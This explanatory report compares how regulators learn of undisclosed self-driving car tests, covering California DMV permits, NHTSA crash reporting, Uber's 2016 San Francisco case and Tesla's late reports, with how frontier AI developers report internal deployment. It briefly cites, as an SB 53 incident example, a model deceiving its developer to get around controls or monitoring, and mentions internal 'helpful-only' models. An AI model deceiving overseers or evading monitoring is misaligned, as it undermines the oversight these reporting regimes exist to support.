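# How regulators learn of undisclosed tests of AI systems and self-driving cars

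## What counts as undisclosed testing, and who should be told?

Bystanders can see a self-driving car on a test run, but there is no outward sign when a company uses its own AI model internally.

Companies in both industries test their systems before selling them so that they can find faults before customers do. Governments have set rules on who must be told about these tests and when. California requires a permit before an autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself on a public road. An AV is a vehicle whose automated system can do the whole driving task under at least some conditions. The rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer and mostly require reports. Companies sometimes break these rules, and much of their activity falls outside them. "Undisclosed testing" loosely refers to both, so it includes legal conduct.

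### From private track to public release

California has an exact definition of "testing" for self-driving cars. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines it as the operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the driving system. The definition excludes driving on a private track, though manufacturers must try out their vehicles under controlled conditions before using public roads. The companion rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, define deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme, which requires a separate permit. A company therefore can't avoid needing a permit by calling its test something else, because it is illegal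 to operate a self-driving car on California's public roads without a testing or deployment permit.

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver in the car, then without a driver, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

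The stages of an AI model are less clearly separated. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access and use only within the organisation that developed it. It distinguishes this from development, when staff are still building the tool and it does no useful work yet. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition, taken from the International AI Safety Report, which also divides external deployment into release to private customers and release to the public. Between internal deployment and public launch, companies often make a limited release, giving selected partners, testers or unwitting users access before announcing the model.

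| Stage | Self-driving car in California | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Simulation and private tracks, with no testing permit | Training and early experiments |
| Testing | The company runs the car on public roads under a testing permit | Staff or invited experts probe what the model can do and how it fails |
| Internal deployment | No close equivalent | Employees, or other AI systems in the company, use the model for real work |
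| Limited release | Members of the public ride free of charge in test cars | Partners and testers get access, or users who do not know which model they are using |
| Public release | Customers ride in or own the cars, under a deployment permit | Customers or the general public can use the model |

Most of the difficulty lies in the gap in the middle of the table. A carmaker that wanted its unreleased AVs to carry parts between two of its own factories would need a permit to use public roads, but a software company can set an unreleased model to work on its own code without such a permit. Kwon and Casper list the signals that normally reveal a released product: its entry on the market, user reports, outside researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. An internal model produces none of these, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

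The internal model can also differ from the public one in what it will do and what it can access. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request because the developer has left out the training to refuse harmful ones. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can receive access that no outside customer's chatbot has, such as permission to edit experimental code or launch training runs. An evaluator who examines the released model may therefore see a more restricted system than the one staff have been using. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole service life. A model that is never released would not reach the point at which product rules usually begin to apply.

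The boundary is also unclear for cars. The California DMV's rules begin at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale. They exclude Level 2 driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout, so the same street test may or may not need a permit, depending on the system. The DMV has tried to stop companies from deciding whether the rules apply simply by choosing a label. Its definition covers vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and its staff may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources.

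### Hidden from whom?

Calling a test "undisclosed" is incomplete without saying who was not told. The term covers three quite different situations, and the examples of them here are invented.

Suppose a large AI developer uses an unreleased model to work on its own software, assesses whether this could lead to a catastrophe, and sends California a summary that describes the model. The state can lawfully know about the model while the public does not. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, exempts such summaries from the state's Public Records Act, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A legislature could have sensible reasons for this exemption. For example, a detailed account of how a model might evade its controls could help people who want that to happen.

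Suppose a start-up fits a van with its own driving system and tests it at night on a disused airfield. Neither the public nor the DMV knows about the test, but it is lawful because the airfield is private and the start-up needs no testing permit there. It would need one to test the van in a public car park, which the DMV counts as a public road. The category of lawful activity unknown to outsiders is probably much larger for AI, given the gaps that Kwon and Casper find in how current laws treat internal use.

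In the third situation, a manufacturer holds a valid testing permit and has listed ten cars with the DMV, but it also tests an eleventh car with the same software on the streets of Fresno. This is an unlawfully undeclared test, even if the regulator knows the company well and is on good terms with it. The California DMV requires the manufacturer to identify every test vehicle by make, model, identification number, licence plate and driving-system software version, in a document that an authorised person signs under penalty of perjury.

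These are easy to confuse. A leak that reveals an unreleased model proves that the public did not know about it, but not whether the regulator did. To show that a company broke a duty to declare an activity, one must establish that a rule covered the activity on the date in question and that the activity is missing from the authority's records. Outsiders will struggle to establish the second point when those records are confidential. A journalist who discovers an internal model cannot look up whether the state already holds a summary about it, and so may be unable to tell whether the secrecy is lawful.

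### Who hears about it

Two agencies matter most for cars. One is the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants and withdraws permission to test in the state. According to the law firm Covington's guide to the rules, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV may send a manufacturer a "Preliminary Information Notice" that requires information on traffic violations, risky vehicle behaviour or unpermitted operations. If the manufacturer doesn't answer in time, the DMV may suspend or revoke its testing permit, ordinarily after 15 days' written notice, but immediately if the testing poses an imminent hazard.

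The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has the legal power to order "any person" to file reports or answer specific questions. It used that power in 2021 to issue the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers prototypes as well as production vehicles. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting crashes with serious consequences, such as a death or a pedestrian struck, and a company that does not comply risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. However, the duty applies only to companies on NHTSA's service list and begins when the agency serves the order on them, so NHTSA must know that a company exists before it can require the company to report.

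NHTSA also learns of some tests in advance, because makers of vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards can apply to it for an exemption. It exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles this way between 2016 and 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). An ordinary car with an added driving system may already meet the standards and so need no exemption.

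In California, AI developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to the office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, it receives two kinds of document under SB 53. Large frontier developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, as defined by SB 53, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrably and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic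 Risk* (2025). The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file incident reports. The state's Attorney General handles penalties.

Cal OES learns about a model because the developer has assessed a risk or had an incident. None of this amounts to a permit, which is how the DMV learns that a manufacturer wants to drive a car.

In Europe, the relevant body is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models call for a detailed model report when a company places such a model on the market, and for reports of serious incidents throughout the model's life. For a system that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that the main document is the developer's safety and security framework, which is much more general than a model report.

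The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute are best understood as assessors, which can examine a model only after someone has told them it exists. Stix and colleagues place both, along with the EU AI Office, among the new institutions that governments have set up to assess AI. Under SB 53, developers send their incident reports and risk summaries to Cal OES rather than CAISI.

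With this many authorities, one can be fully informed while another knows nothing. NHTSA may not know about a test car on the DMV's list until the car crashes. California has reduced the opposite risk, that NHTSA knows about a crash and the DMV doesn't, by requiring permit holders to give the DMV the full crash reports they prepare under NHTSA's order.

### First detection

Before the Standing General Order, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation "in an ad hoc manner", from media reports, police and other local bodies, or companies that volunteered the information. Here, "first detection" means the channel through which an authority first learned of an undeclared activity, not whatever later confirmed it.

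The two are easy to confuse because official files mostly record confirmation. In the Fresno example, a resident films the eleventh car and a local newspaper publishes the clip. Someone at the DMV reads the article and sends the manufacturer a notice, the manufacturer admits the test, and the DMV suspends its permit. The DMV learns of the test only through the newspaper, but the file contains a notice, an admission and a suspension, so a reader could conclude that the DMV detected it through the permit system. The permit system is still valuable here because it lets the DMV turn a video clip into an established violation with a penalty.

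Even with mandatory reporting, a regulator may first learn of a crash from the press. Under NHTSA's order, a company has "notice" of a crash once it receives information from any source, including media reports. A company can read about a crash in the press and comply by filing its report within five days, but NHTSA's staff may have seen the article before the report arrived. A report in the agency's database shows that the duty to report worked, but the database may not hold the dates needed to determine whether the agency learned anything new from the report.

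A harder problem is that known cases are only the ones somebody found. Suppose there are *N* undeclared tests and authorities discover each with probability *p*. The expected number of known cases is then *p* × *N*. Ten known cases fit equally well with 11 undeclared tests, of which authorities find nine in ten, or 100, of which they find one in ten. The count gives only the product, so a regulator who wants to estimate *N* needs separate evidence about *p*.

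The problem gets worse when *p* varies with the kind of activity, as it surely does here. Imagine 100 undeclared street tests, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and 100 undeclared internal deployments, each with a 2% chance. On average, the authorities will learn of 50 street tests and two internal deployments. Anyone working from the list of known cases would conclude that carmakers offend 25 times as often as AI developers, even though the actual numbers in this example are equal. The same distortion affects comparisons over time. If known cases rise after a new reporting duty takes effect, companies may be hiding more, or the authority may be learning of a larger share of the same activity.

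It would be no more reassuring if no authority had ever found an undeclared internal deployment. That could mean that there were none, or that *p*, the chance of detecting one, was close to zero. We should expect *p* to be very low for an activity with no outward signs.

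## Do permits reveal self-driving tests that nobody declared?

Google tested self-driving cars in California before the state had a permit for them. In 2012 the legislature told the DMV to write rules, and the DMV adopted the first testing rules in 2014, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). Google showed off a self-driving Toyota Prius taking a blind man to Taco Bell in 2012, according to Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014). Thanawala's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (2016) reported that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had disclosed 29 accidents on public streets since 2010.

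The DMV issued its first 29 permits that September, one for each car. Google received 25, for modified Lexus SUVs, and Audi and Mercedes-Benz received two each, according to The Verge's *Google’s self-driving cars and others get permits to drive in California*. Most of the first permits therefore covered a programme that people already knew about.

A permit system collects information from companies that apply, but it is much less clear that it exposes companies that don't. In the best-documented case, the permit system did not reveal Uber's undeclared test in 2016, though it did help the state stop it.

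### What a company files

California's current rules date from 28 April 2026. The DMV opened its proposal for comment in April 2025 and revised it twice the following winter. The final text, the *Order to Adopt*, requires the "manufacturer" to apply for a permit. That term includes anyone who installs autonomous technology in a vehicle, so a software company that fits its own system to a Volvo needs a permit even if it has never built a car.

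To test with a safety driver, the company must prove that it could pay $5 million in damages. It must also give the DMV an outline of its driver training and the name and licence number of every test driver. In addition, it must describe its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The application costs $3,600 and covers up to ten cars and 20 drivers. The permit lasts two years.

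The company must also list each car. The California DMV has added the software version to that list so that it can track traffic safety risks by version, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Each car's registration card must identify it as a test vehicle, and the car must carry a copy of the permit. To add an eleventh car later, the company files a revised application and pays $70.

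Testing without a driver requires a second permit, for which the company must certify that it has told local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when testing will begin, what days and times it will test, and how many vehicles it will use. A company testing with a safety driver doesn't have to give this notice. Its permit covers every public road in the state, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), so the DMV can have a complete list of a company's cars without knowing which city they are in. Commercial deployment requires a third permit, and Covington notes that robotaxi operators must separately satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission.

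Once testing starts, the permit holder must report each car's autonomous miles every month. This duty began in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. A company that did no autonomous testing in a month must report that too. A company that hides a test must therefore file a false report, whereas before it might only have stayed silent.

All of this information comes from the company, and none of it would alert the DMV to a car the company had left off its list. Police notices are the closest thing to an independent check. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an AV break a traffic law can issue a notice that records the licence plate, which the DMV could compare with its list. But if the officer pulls the car over, the manufacturer is responsible for forwarding the notice to the DMV, so a company with an undeclared car would have to report itself. The officer must send the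 DMV a copy only when there was no traffic stop. In either case, the officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged, which may be hard to do with a car that isn't labelled as a test vehicle.

The rules let the DMV demand information from a manufacturer after a credible report from another agency or the public, or after an incident appears on a "publicly accessible" platform. A resident's video could be enough to start an inquiry.

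### Uber in San Francisco

Uber's self-driving cars were on the streets of San Francisco by early September 2016. *Self-Driving Ubers Appear in San Francisco* (Morris, 2016) reported a sighting by the local news site SFist on 4 September, and Uber declined to comment.

The DMV's account comes from emails that The Verge obtained through a public records request. Hawkins reports in *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show* that Uber first told the DMV about its testing at a meeting on 16 September. Four days later, Business Insider published a video of one of the cars on Market Street and pointed out that Uber had no approval to test autonomous vehicles in California. The next day, the DMV's deputy counsel, Brian Soublet, asked Uber whether the car was driving in autonomous mode.

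Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied that according to the company's logs a human had been driving and the car was only collecting mapping data. Soublet answered within minutes that having such logs suggested the car had an autonomous mode, and advised Uber to apply for a permit. Levandowski refused. He described the equipment as "cool safety technology" similar to Tesla's Autopilot, and later wrote, "We don't do AV testing." Hawkins notes that a reporter from The Verge had ridden in one of Uber's cars in San Francisco before the public launch, and the car drove itself for long stretches.

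Uber and the California DMV disagreed about whether Uber's cars met the state's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle. The law, as Hawkins quotes it, defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology capable of driving it without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Levandowski argued that Uber's cars did not have this capability because a person had to monitor them at all times. The DMV interpreted the definition as referring to the technology in the car, whether or not someone was behind the wheel.

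Uber's reading has some basis, since the word "monitoring" is in the law. But the worse a system drives, the more it needs a human to watch it, so under this reading the cars that most needed oversight would have had the strongest claim to be exempt from the permit. Witnesses had seen Uber's Volvos fail to stop for red lights. After the launch, according to Thanawala, Uber said that one such incident, outside the Museum of Modern Art, showed why its cars required constant monitoring and therefore no permit.

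On 14 December, Uber began offering rides to the public without having told the DMV that it planned to carry passengers. Soublet sent Uber a letter the same day, which Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) printed in full. He wrote that 20 companies already had approval to test 130 vehicles with more than 480 drivers, and that Uber's launch would have been allowed if it had first obtained a permit. He said the DMV would take legal action unless Uber immediately agreed to stop and apply for one.

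Two days later Uber publicly defied the demand (Reuters, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016). The state's Attorney General then asked the company to remove the cars from the roads immediately (*'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber ended the pilot. According to KQED's *Uber to State*, it was not clear which happened first.

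Uber had no testing permit for the DMV to revoke, so the DMV revoked the cars' ordinary registrations instead, on the ground that they did not mark the cars as test vehicles. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, but only if the company has a permit. Against a company that never applied, it still has to rely on registrations and the courts, or on the threat of refusing a later application. It was unwilling to use that threat in 2016. On the day it revoked the registrations, its director promised to expedite Uber's application. Uber sent the fleet to Arizona and applied the following March.

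Judging by the emails, the DMV learned of the tests from Uber. DMV staff may also have read the newspaper reports from early September, but the published correspondence doesn't show whether they did. Either way, the permit system didn't reveal the tests. It helped afterward, because Business Insider and the DMV could both check immediately that Uber had no permit, and a sighting of a strange car became a legal question the next day.

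Even so, the DMV knew of the cars for three months before it acted. In September, Uber claimed that a human had been driving, which left the DMV without clear proof of a violation. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the DMV inspected the car or obtained the logs. In December, Uber supplied the proof in its own announcement, which Soublet's letter quoted. The announcement advertised "self-driving technology" and said that Uber would improve it through "real-world operations". A company that had announced nothing and carried no passengers might have kept testing for much longer.

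The DMV also depended on others to learn how the cars drove. Uber blamed human error when its cars ran red lights. But internal documents seen by The New York Times showed that the cars were driving themselves when they ran six of the lights, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*.

### When a test car does not count as autonomous

Levandowski had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2016, when he was running Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber later bought, the City of Palo Alto asked the DMV about Otto's trucks. The DMV sent an investigator to his house. Afterwards, Levandowski told Uber's chief executive in a text message quoted by Gizmodo that the officials were happy with his answers.

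At the time, California did not allow testing of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on its roads, so Otto could not have obtained a permit. No list of permits would have included its trucks, whether they were autonomous and therefore illegal to test, or had only driver assistance, which the rules did not cover.

In February 2017, Otto told the DMV and the California Highway Patrol that its trucks in California could not drive without a person actively monitoring them. The DMV then received a document about Otto's tests in Colorado and looked into the company again, according to The Verge. That June, the two agencies visited Otto and concluded that it was developing a Level 2 system, which needed no permit.

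The official classification came 14 months after Palo Alto's inquiry. The site visit could only show what the trucks could do in June 2017, which may not be what they could do when the city first asked. Driving systems change with every software update, so an inspection can show whether a test needed a permit only if it happens close to the time of the test.

Tesla's case is different because the company has a permit. According to CBT News, Tesla may test autonomous vehicles in California with a safety driver and has not applied for any further permits. Yet Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. Its total since 2016 is 562 miles, according to The Truth International. All permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the year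 to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

Tesla treats the driving software in its customers' cars as Level 2 driver assistance. Miles driven with such software don't count as autonomous testing, no matter how much of the steering and braking it does. Tesla's count of zero autonomous test miles is therefore very weak evidence of how far its software drove in California or how much the company learned from those miles.

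Tesla's zero reported miles don't prove a violation, because Tesla had nothing to report if the Level 2 label is correct. The DMV's mileage records look the same whether a company has stopped developing its system on California's roads or is developing it there under another label.

Reporting no miles does delay Tesla's progress toward driverless testing. Its 562 miles are about 1% of the 50,000 it needs before it can apply to test without a safety driver. Elon Musk had said repeatedly for more than a year that a driverless Tesla service in California was months away, pending approval from regulators. To get that approval, Tesla will have to test under its permit and declare the miles. A company content to keep a human at the wheel doesn't have this incentive to declare its tests.

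The 2026 rules address Uber's old argument directly by treating a car as an autonomous test vehicle even if a person inside monitors it and is ready to take over. The DMV's broad definition of an autonomous vehicle also makes relabelling harder. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added media reports and other examples of acceptable evidence to make the definition clearer to companies. An executive's promise to investors of a driverless car could presumably now count as evidence against the company's own Level 2 label. But the testing rules do not set up routine inspections of companies that claim to be at Level 2, so someone still has to give the DMV a reason to question a company's label.

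### Lighter rules elsewhere

Uber ran the same kind of programme in Pittsburgh under looser rules. It began offering rides there in September 2016 with four cars, out of a test fleet of more than a dozen, according to Fortune (2016). Uber invited reporters from dozens of publications to try the cars, but it had no duty to release any information about crashes. In California, permit holders had to report every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and the state made these reports public.

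The public can therefore learn of a test without a permit if the company wants publicity. In this comparison, the permit added information about how the cars performed, which a company has less reason to volunteer.

Strict rules can also lead companies to test where a regulator can't see them. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* noted that the Silicon Valley company Aurora tested its self-driving trucks in Texas while California still banned heavy autonomous vehicles. The ban left the California DMV's list of autonomous trucks empty, but development continued in Texas.

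The new rules give the DMV some of this information. A truck company needs 500,000 test miles with a safety driver, and it can drive up to 400,000 of them in other states. To count the out-of-state miles, it must give the DMV the reports that California would have required, including reports of crashes, system failures and hard braking. So the DMV can learn about tests in Texas, but only after they are over and only from companies that want to come to California.

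### Do permits deter hidden tests?

Defenders of permits can reply that it is unfair to judge permits by the number of secret tests they uncover. If companies expect trouble for testing without a permit, they will apply for one, and there will be fewer secret tests to find.

The growth in permit holders gives this argument some support. Three companies had permits in September 2014, and 20 had them by December 2016. By October 2018, 60 companies had permits, with nearly 300 vehicles, according to The Verge (2018). These companies applied even though the public would learn of their crashes. Uber also changed its position, and when it was discussing its application in March 2017, at least 23 other companies had permits, according to Fortune (2017).

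Regulators can't tell from the number of permits what share of testers complied. In December 2016, 20 companies had permits and one company, Uber, was known to be testing without one, so at most 20 out of 21 testers, or about 95%, complied. If another five companies were testing unnoticed, the true figure was 20 out of 26, or 77%, but the DMV's list would still have had 20 names on it.

Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. In March 2025 the DMV listed 30 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, half the 2018 total. Companies may have closed, merged or moved their tests to other states, and some may have decided that their systems were Level 2. The list alone doesn't show whether companies are testing less or declaring less of their testing.

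A company that cares only about money will hide a test if the benefit of hiding it is greater than the loss from being found out multiplied by the chance that the authorities find out. For example, if secrecy is worth $1 million and discovery would cost $10 million, the company will hide the test whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%.

Hawkins thinks Uber likely didn't apply for a permit because it didn't want to reveal how often its drivers had to take over, and legal experts who spoke to The Drive suspected the same. This is a guess about motives, and Uber always maintained that the law didn't apply to its cars. But it would explain an otherwise puzzling refusal, since a permit cost $150 at the time and the fee probably wasn't the reason. Requiring permit holders to disclose more can also give companies more to gain by not applying.

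Uber's loss was moderate. It had to end its pilot after a week and move its cars, but the DMV offered to speed up its application on the same day.

The chance of discovery, *p*, depends mostly on things outside the permit system. Uber's cars carried conspicuous sensors through central San Francisco, where journalists and residents could film them. Otto's trucks worried a city government. An ordinary-looking car on a quiet road at night would be much harder to notice, and permit rules would do little to change that. The rules mainly raise *L*, by making the undeclared test illegal and giving the state grounds to stop it. The DMV needs people who will notice the car and report it to raise *p*.

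Permits also give companies a reason to declare their tests. A company with only a testing permit can't charge passengers, and it can't remove the safety driver until it has declared enough miles. A company that hopes to run a robotaxi business in California will therefore have to declare its testing sooner or later. This incentive is strong for a company like Waymo but weak for one that only wants to collect data on California's streets and sell its product elsewhere.

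## What do disengagement and crash reports reveal?

The DMV learns who is testing from a permit application, but it has relied on reports that companies write about their own vehicles to learn how the cars behave on the road. The best known was the disengagement report, which California dropped in April 2026. NHTSA has also collected crash reports from companies across the country since 2021.

Disengagement and crash reports could reveal an event the regulator hadn't heard of (such as a crash on a quiet road), a concealed detail of an event it already knew about (such as whether the car was driving itself), or an undeclared testing programme. Crash reports have a good record of revealing events, but their record on details is mixed. In the cases below, the regulators already knew that the company was operating such vehicles.

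### Miles per disengagement

Under the old rules, each company with a testing permit sent the DMV a yearly report of how many miles its cars had driven themselves, when the automated system had disengaged, and why. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, defines these disengagements as switches out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car with no driver, a disengagement was a shutdown needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

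The usual summary of these reports is the number of miles driven per disengagement. A company whose cars drove 100,000 miles with 20 disengagements has a rate of 5,000 miles per disengagement. A company whose cars drove 10,000 miles with 10 disengagements has a rate of 1,000, so it looks five times worse.

That comparison is fair only if both companies drove on similar roads. Suppose companies A and B use identical software, which disengages once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in city centres. Each company drives 10,000 miles. Company A drives 9,000 of them on motorways and 1,000 in city centres, so it should expect 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 disengagements, or one about every 3,400 miles. Company B does the reverse, so it should expect 0.1 + 18 = 18.1 disengagements, or one about every 550 miles, which is about six times as many as Company A with the same software.

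Companies also had to decide which takeovers to report. If a test driver takes over because a cyclist wobbles, the driver may have prevented a crash or may just have been cautious. The definition in the Assembly's paper covers only takeovers needed for safety, but the California DMV says the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies probably interpreted the rule in different ways too.

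A company can also improve its miles per disengagement by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes its tests more dangerous.

Companies had to report disengagements only for cars under a testing permit. When a company moved its cars to a deployment permit, the DMV lost this information, just as the cars began to carry paying passengers. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

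### What California collects instead

In February 2026, the California DMV (2026) published the disengagement reports for the year to November 2025. Two months later, the new rules abolished the requirement to file these reports. The department said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report four other things.

| New report | What a company must report | Permits covered |
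|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
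| Mileage | Total vehicle miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

The hard-braking report requires the least judgement, because the car's instruments can measure whether it crossed the threshold. It may also reveal needless braking, which crash reports tend to obscure. If a self-driving car brakes for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the crash looks like the other driver's fault. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the AV crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a journal article cited by the California State Assembly. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over needless braking after receiving complaints, and closed the case in 2024 when Cruise recalled its software.

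The system-failure report still depends on the company's judgement. Companies and other interested parties asked for it to replace the disengagement report, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. If a test car misjudges a gap in oncoming traffic while every component works as designed, and the driver grabs the wheel, the old rules counted that as a disengagement. The company could now argue that nothing malfunctioned, although the definition of a system failure includes degraded performance. The DMV should get a cleaner count of failures, but it may hear less about near misses.

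The immobilisation report fills a gap in what the DMV knew. Driverless cars were often stopping in traffic, but the DMV learned of these incidents only through social media and news reports, according to the Assembly's paper. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority had to rely on emergency calls for evidence of the stops in a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission. The authority warned that the known stops were probably a fraction of the total, because most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stalled car, and many witnesses wouldn't think of calling 911.

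The new report may still miss many stops. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Yet Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips. A car that blocks a street for ten minutes and then drives off by itself isn't immobilised under the DMV's definition, so many of those stops might not have needed a report.

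### NHTSA's crash reports

The Standing General Order covers crashes on public roads throughout the United States. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports 106 companies on the service list. They include carmakers, chip designers, a bus operator and small robotics start-ups.

A company must report a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. An attempt to engage the system also counts, even if it failed. Without the 30-second margin, crashes in which the system disengaged just before impact would not appear in the data.

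In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier, so a rule that covered only systems running at the moment of impact would have excluded this crash. Tiny rounding errors in the software had made the car's location data appear not to match, so the system turned itself off. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit after learning of the accident, and Pony.ai fixed the code and recalled three vehicles.

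The reporting deadlines have changed twice. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in May 2023 set a five-day deadline for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and abolished the one-day deadline. Companies must now report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For an AV, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report an AV's less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month, but they don't have to report less serious crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance.

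The 2025 amendment also exempted some minor AV crashes from reporting. If another vehicle hits an AV and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, the company usually doesn't have to report the crash. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which somebody bumps into a stationary car, and it considers minor collisions less likely to be informative. This seems reasonable for an agency that looks for serious defects, but small rear-end bumps could also be an early sign of a car that brakes too abruptly, and NHTSA will now see fewer of them.

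Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but it makes it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. California, by contrast, now requires permit holders to file monthly mileage reports even when they have nothing to report.

The order is due to run until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA said it would keep the order in its current form and planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. It also asked the federal Office of Management and Budget to approve the data collection for another three years, because people can ignore a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. If the order ended, California would still require companies to send its DMV crash reports in the federal format.

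In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, in fog, glare and other conditions of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists Standing General Order reports as the prompt for the case, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. This is good evidence that crash reports can lead a regulator to a possible defect. The reports didn't reveal that the system existed, since Tesla was already selling it to the public.

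### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on 19 August 2025, according to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). In its opening summary, NHTSA wrote that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time required most of them within one or five days of the date Tesla received notice. Tesla sent many late reports in one batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

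NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists more than 120 crash reports that may have been filed late. For each one, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash. Tesla's liability may depend on the answer, because the deadline runs from notice rather than from the crash. Suppose a car crashed in January but its data didn't reach Tesla until June. A report five days later would be on time. If the data arrived in January but nobody looked at it until June, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice since January, because the order counts information from any internal source, including vehicle reports.

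At a fine of $27,874 a day, a single report filed 180 days late could cost about $5 million. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which is equivalent to about 5,000 days of fines. If Tesla had filed 120 reports an average of six weeks late, its potential fines would already have reached that maximum.

NHTSA sent a revised letter on 10 October with more questions about how Tesla found out about the crashes. The order's form has a field for the source of the company's information. According to NHTSA, Tesla's entries for the late reports included "Internal Data Process Review", "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "NTSB" (the federal board that investigates major accidents). NHTSA asked Tesla to explain each label in more detail. The labels suggest that Tesla learned of some crashes because a person mentioned them or asked for data, not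 because the car sent an alert.

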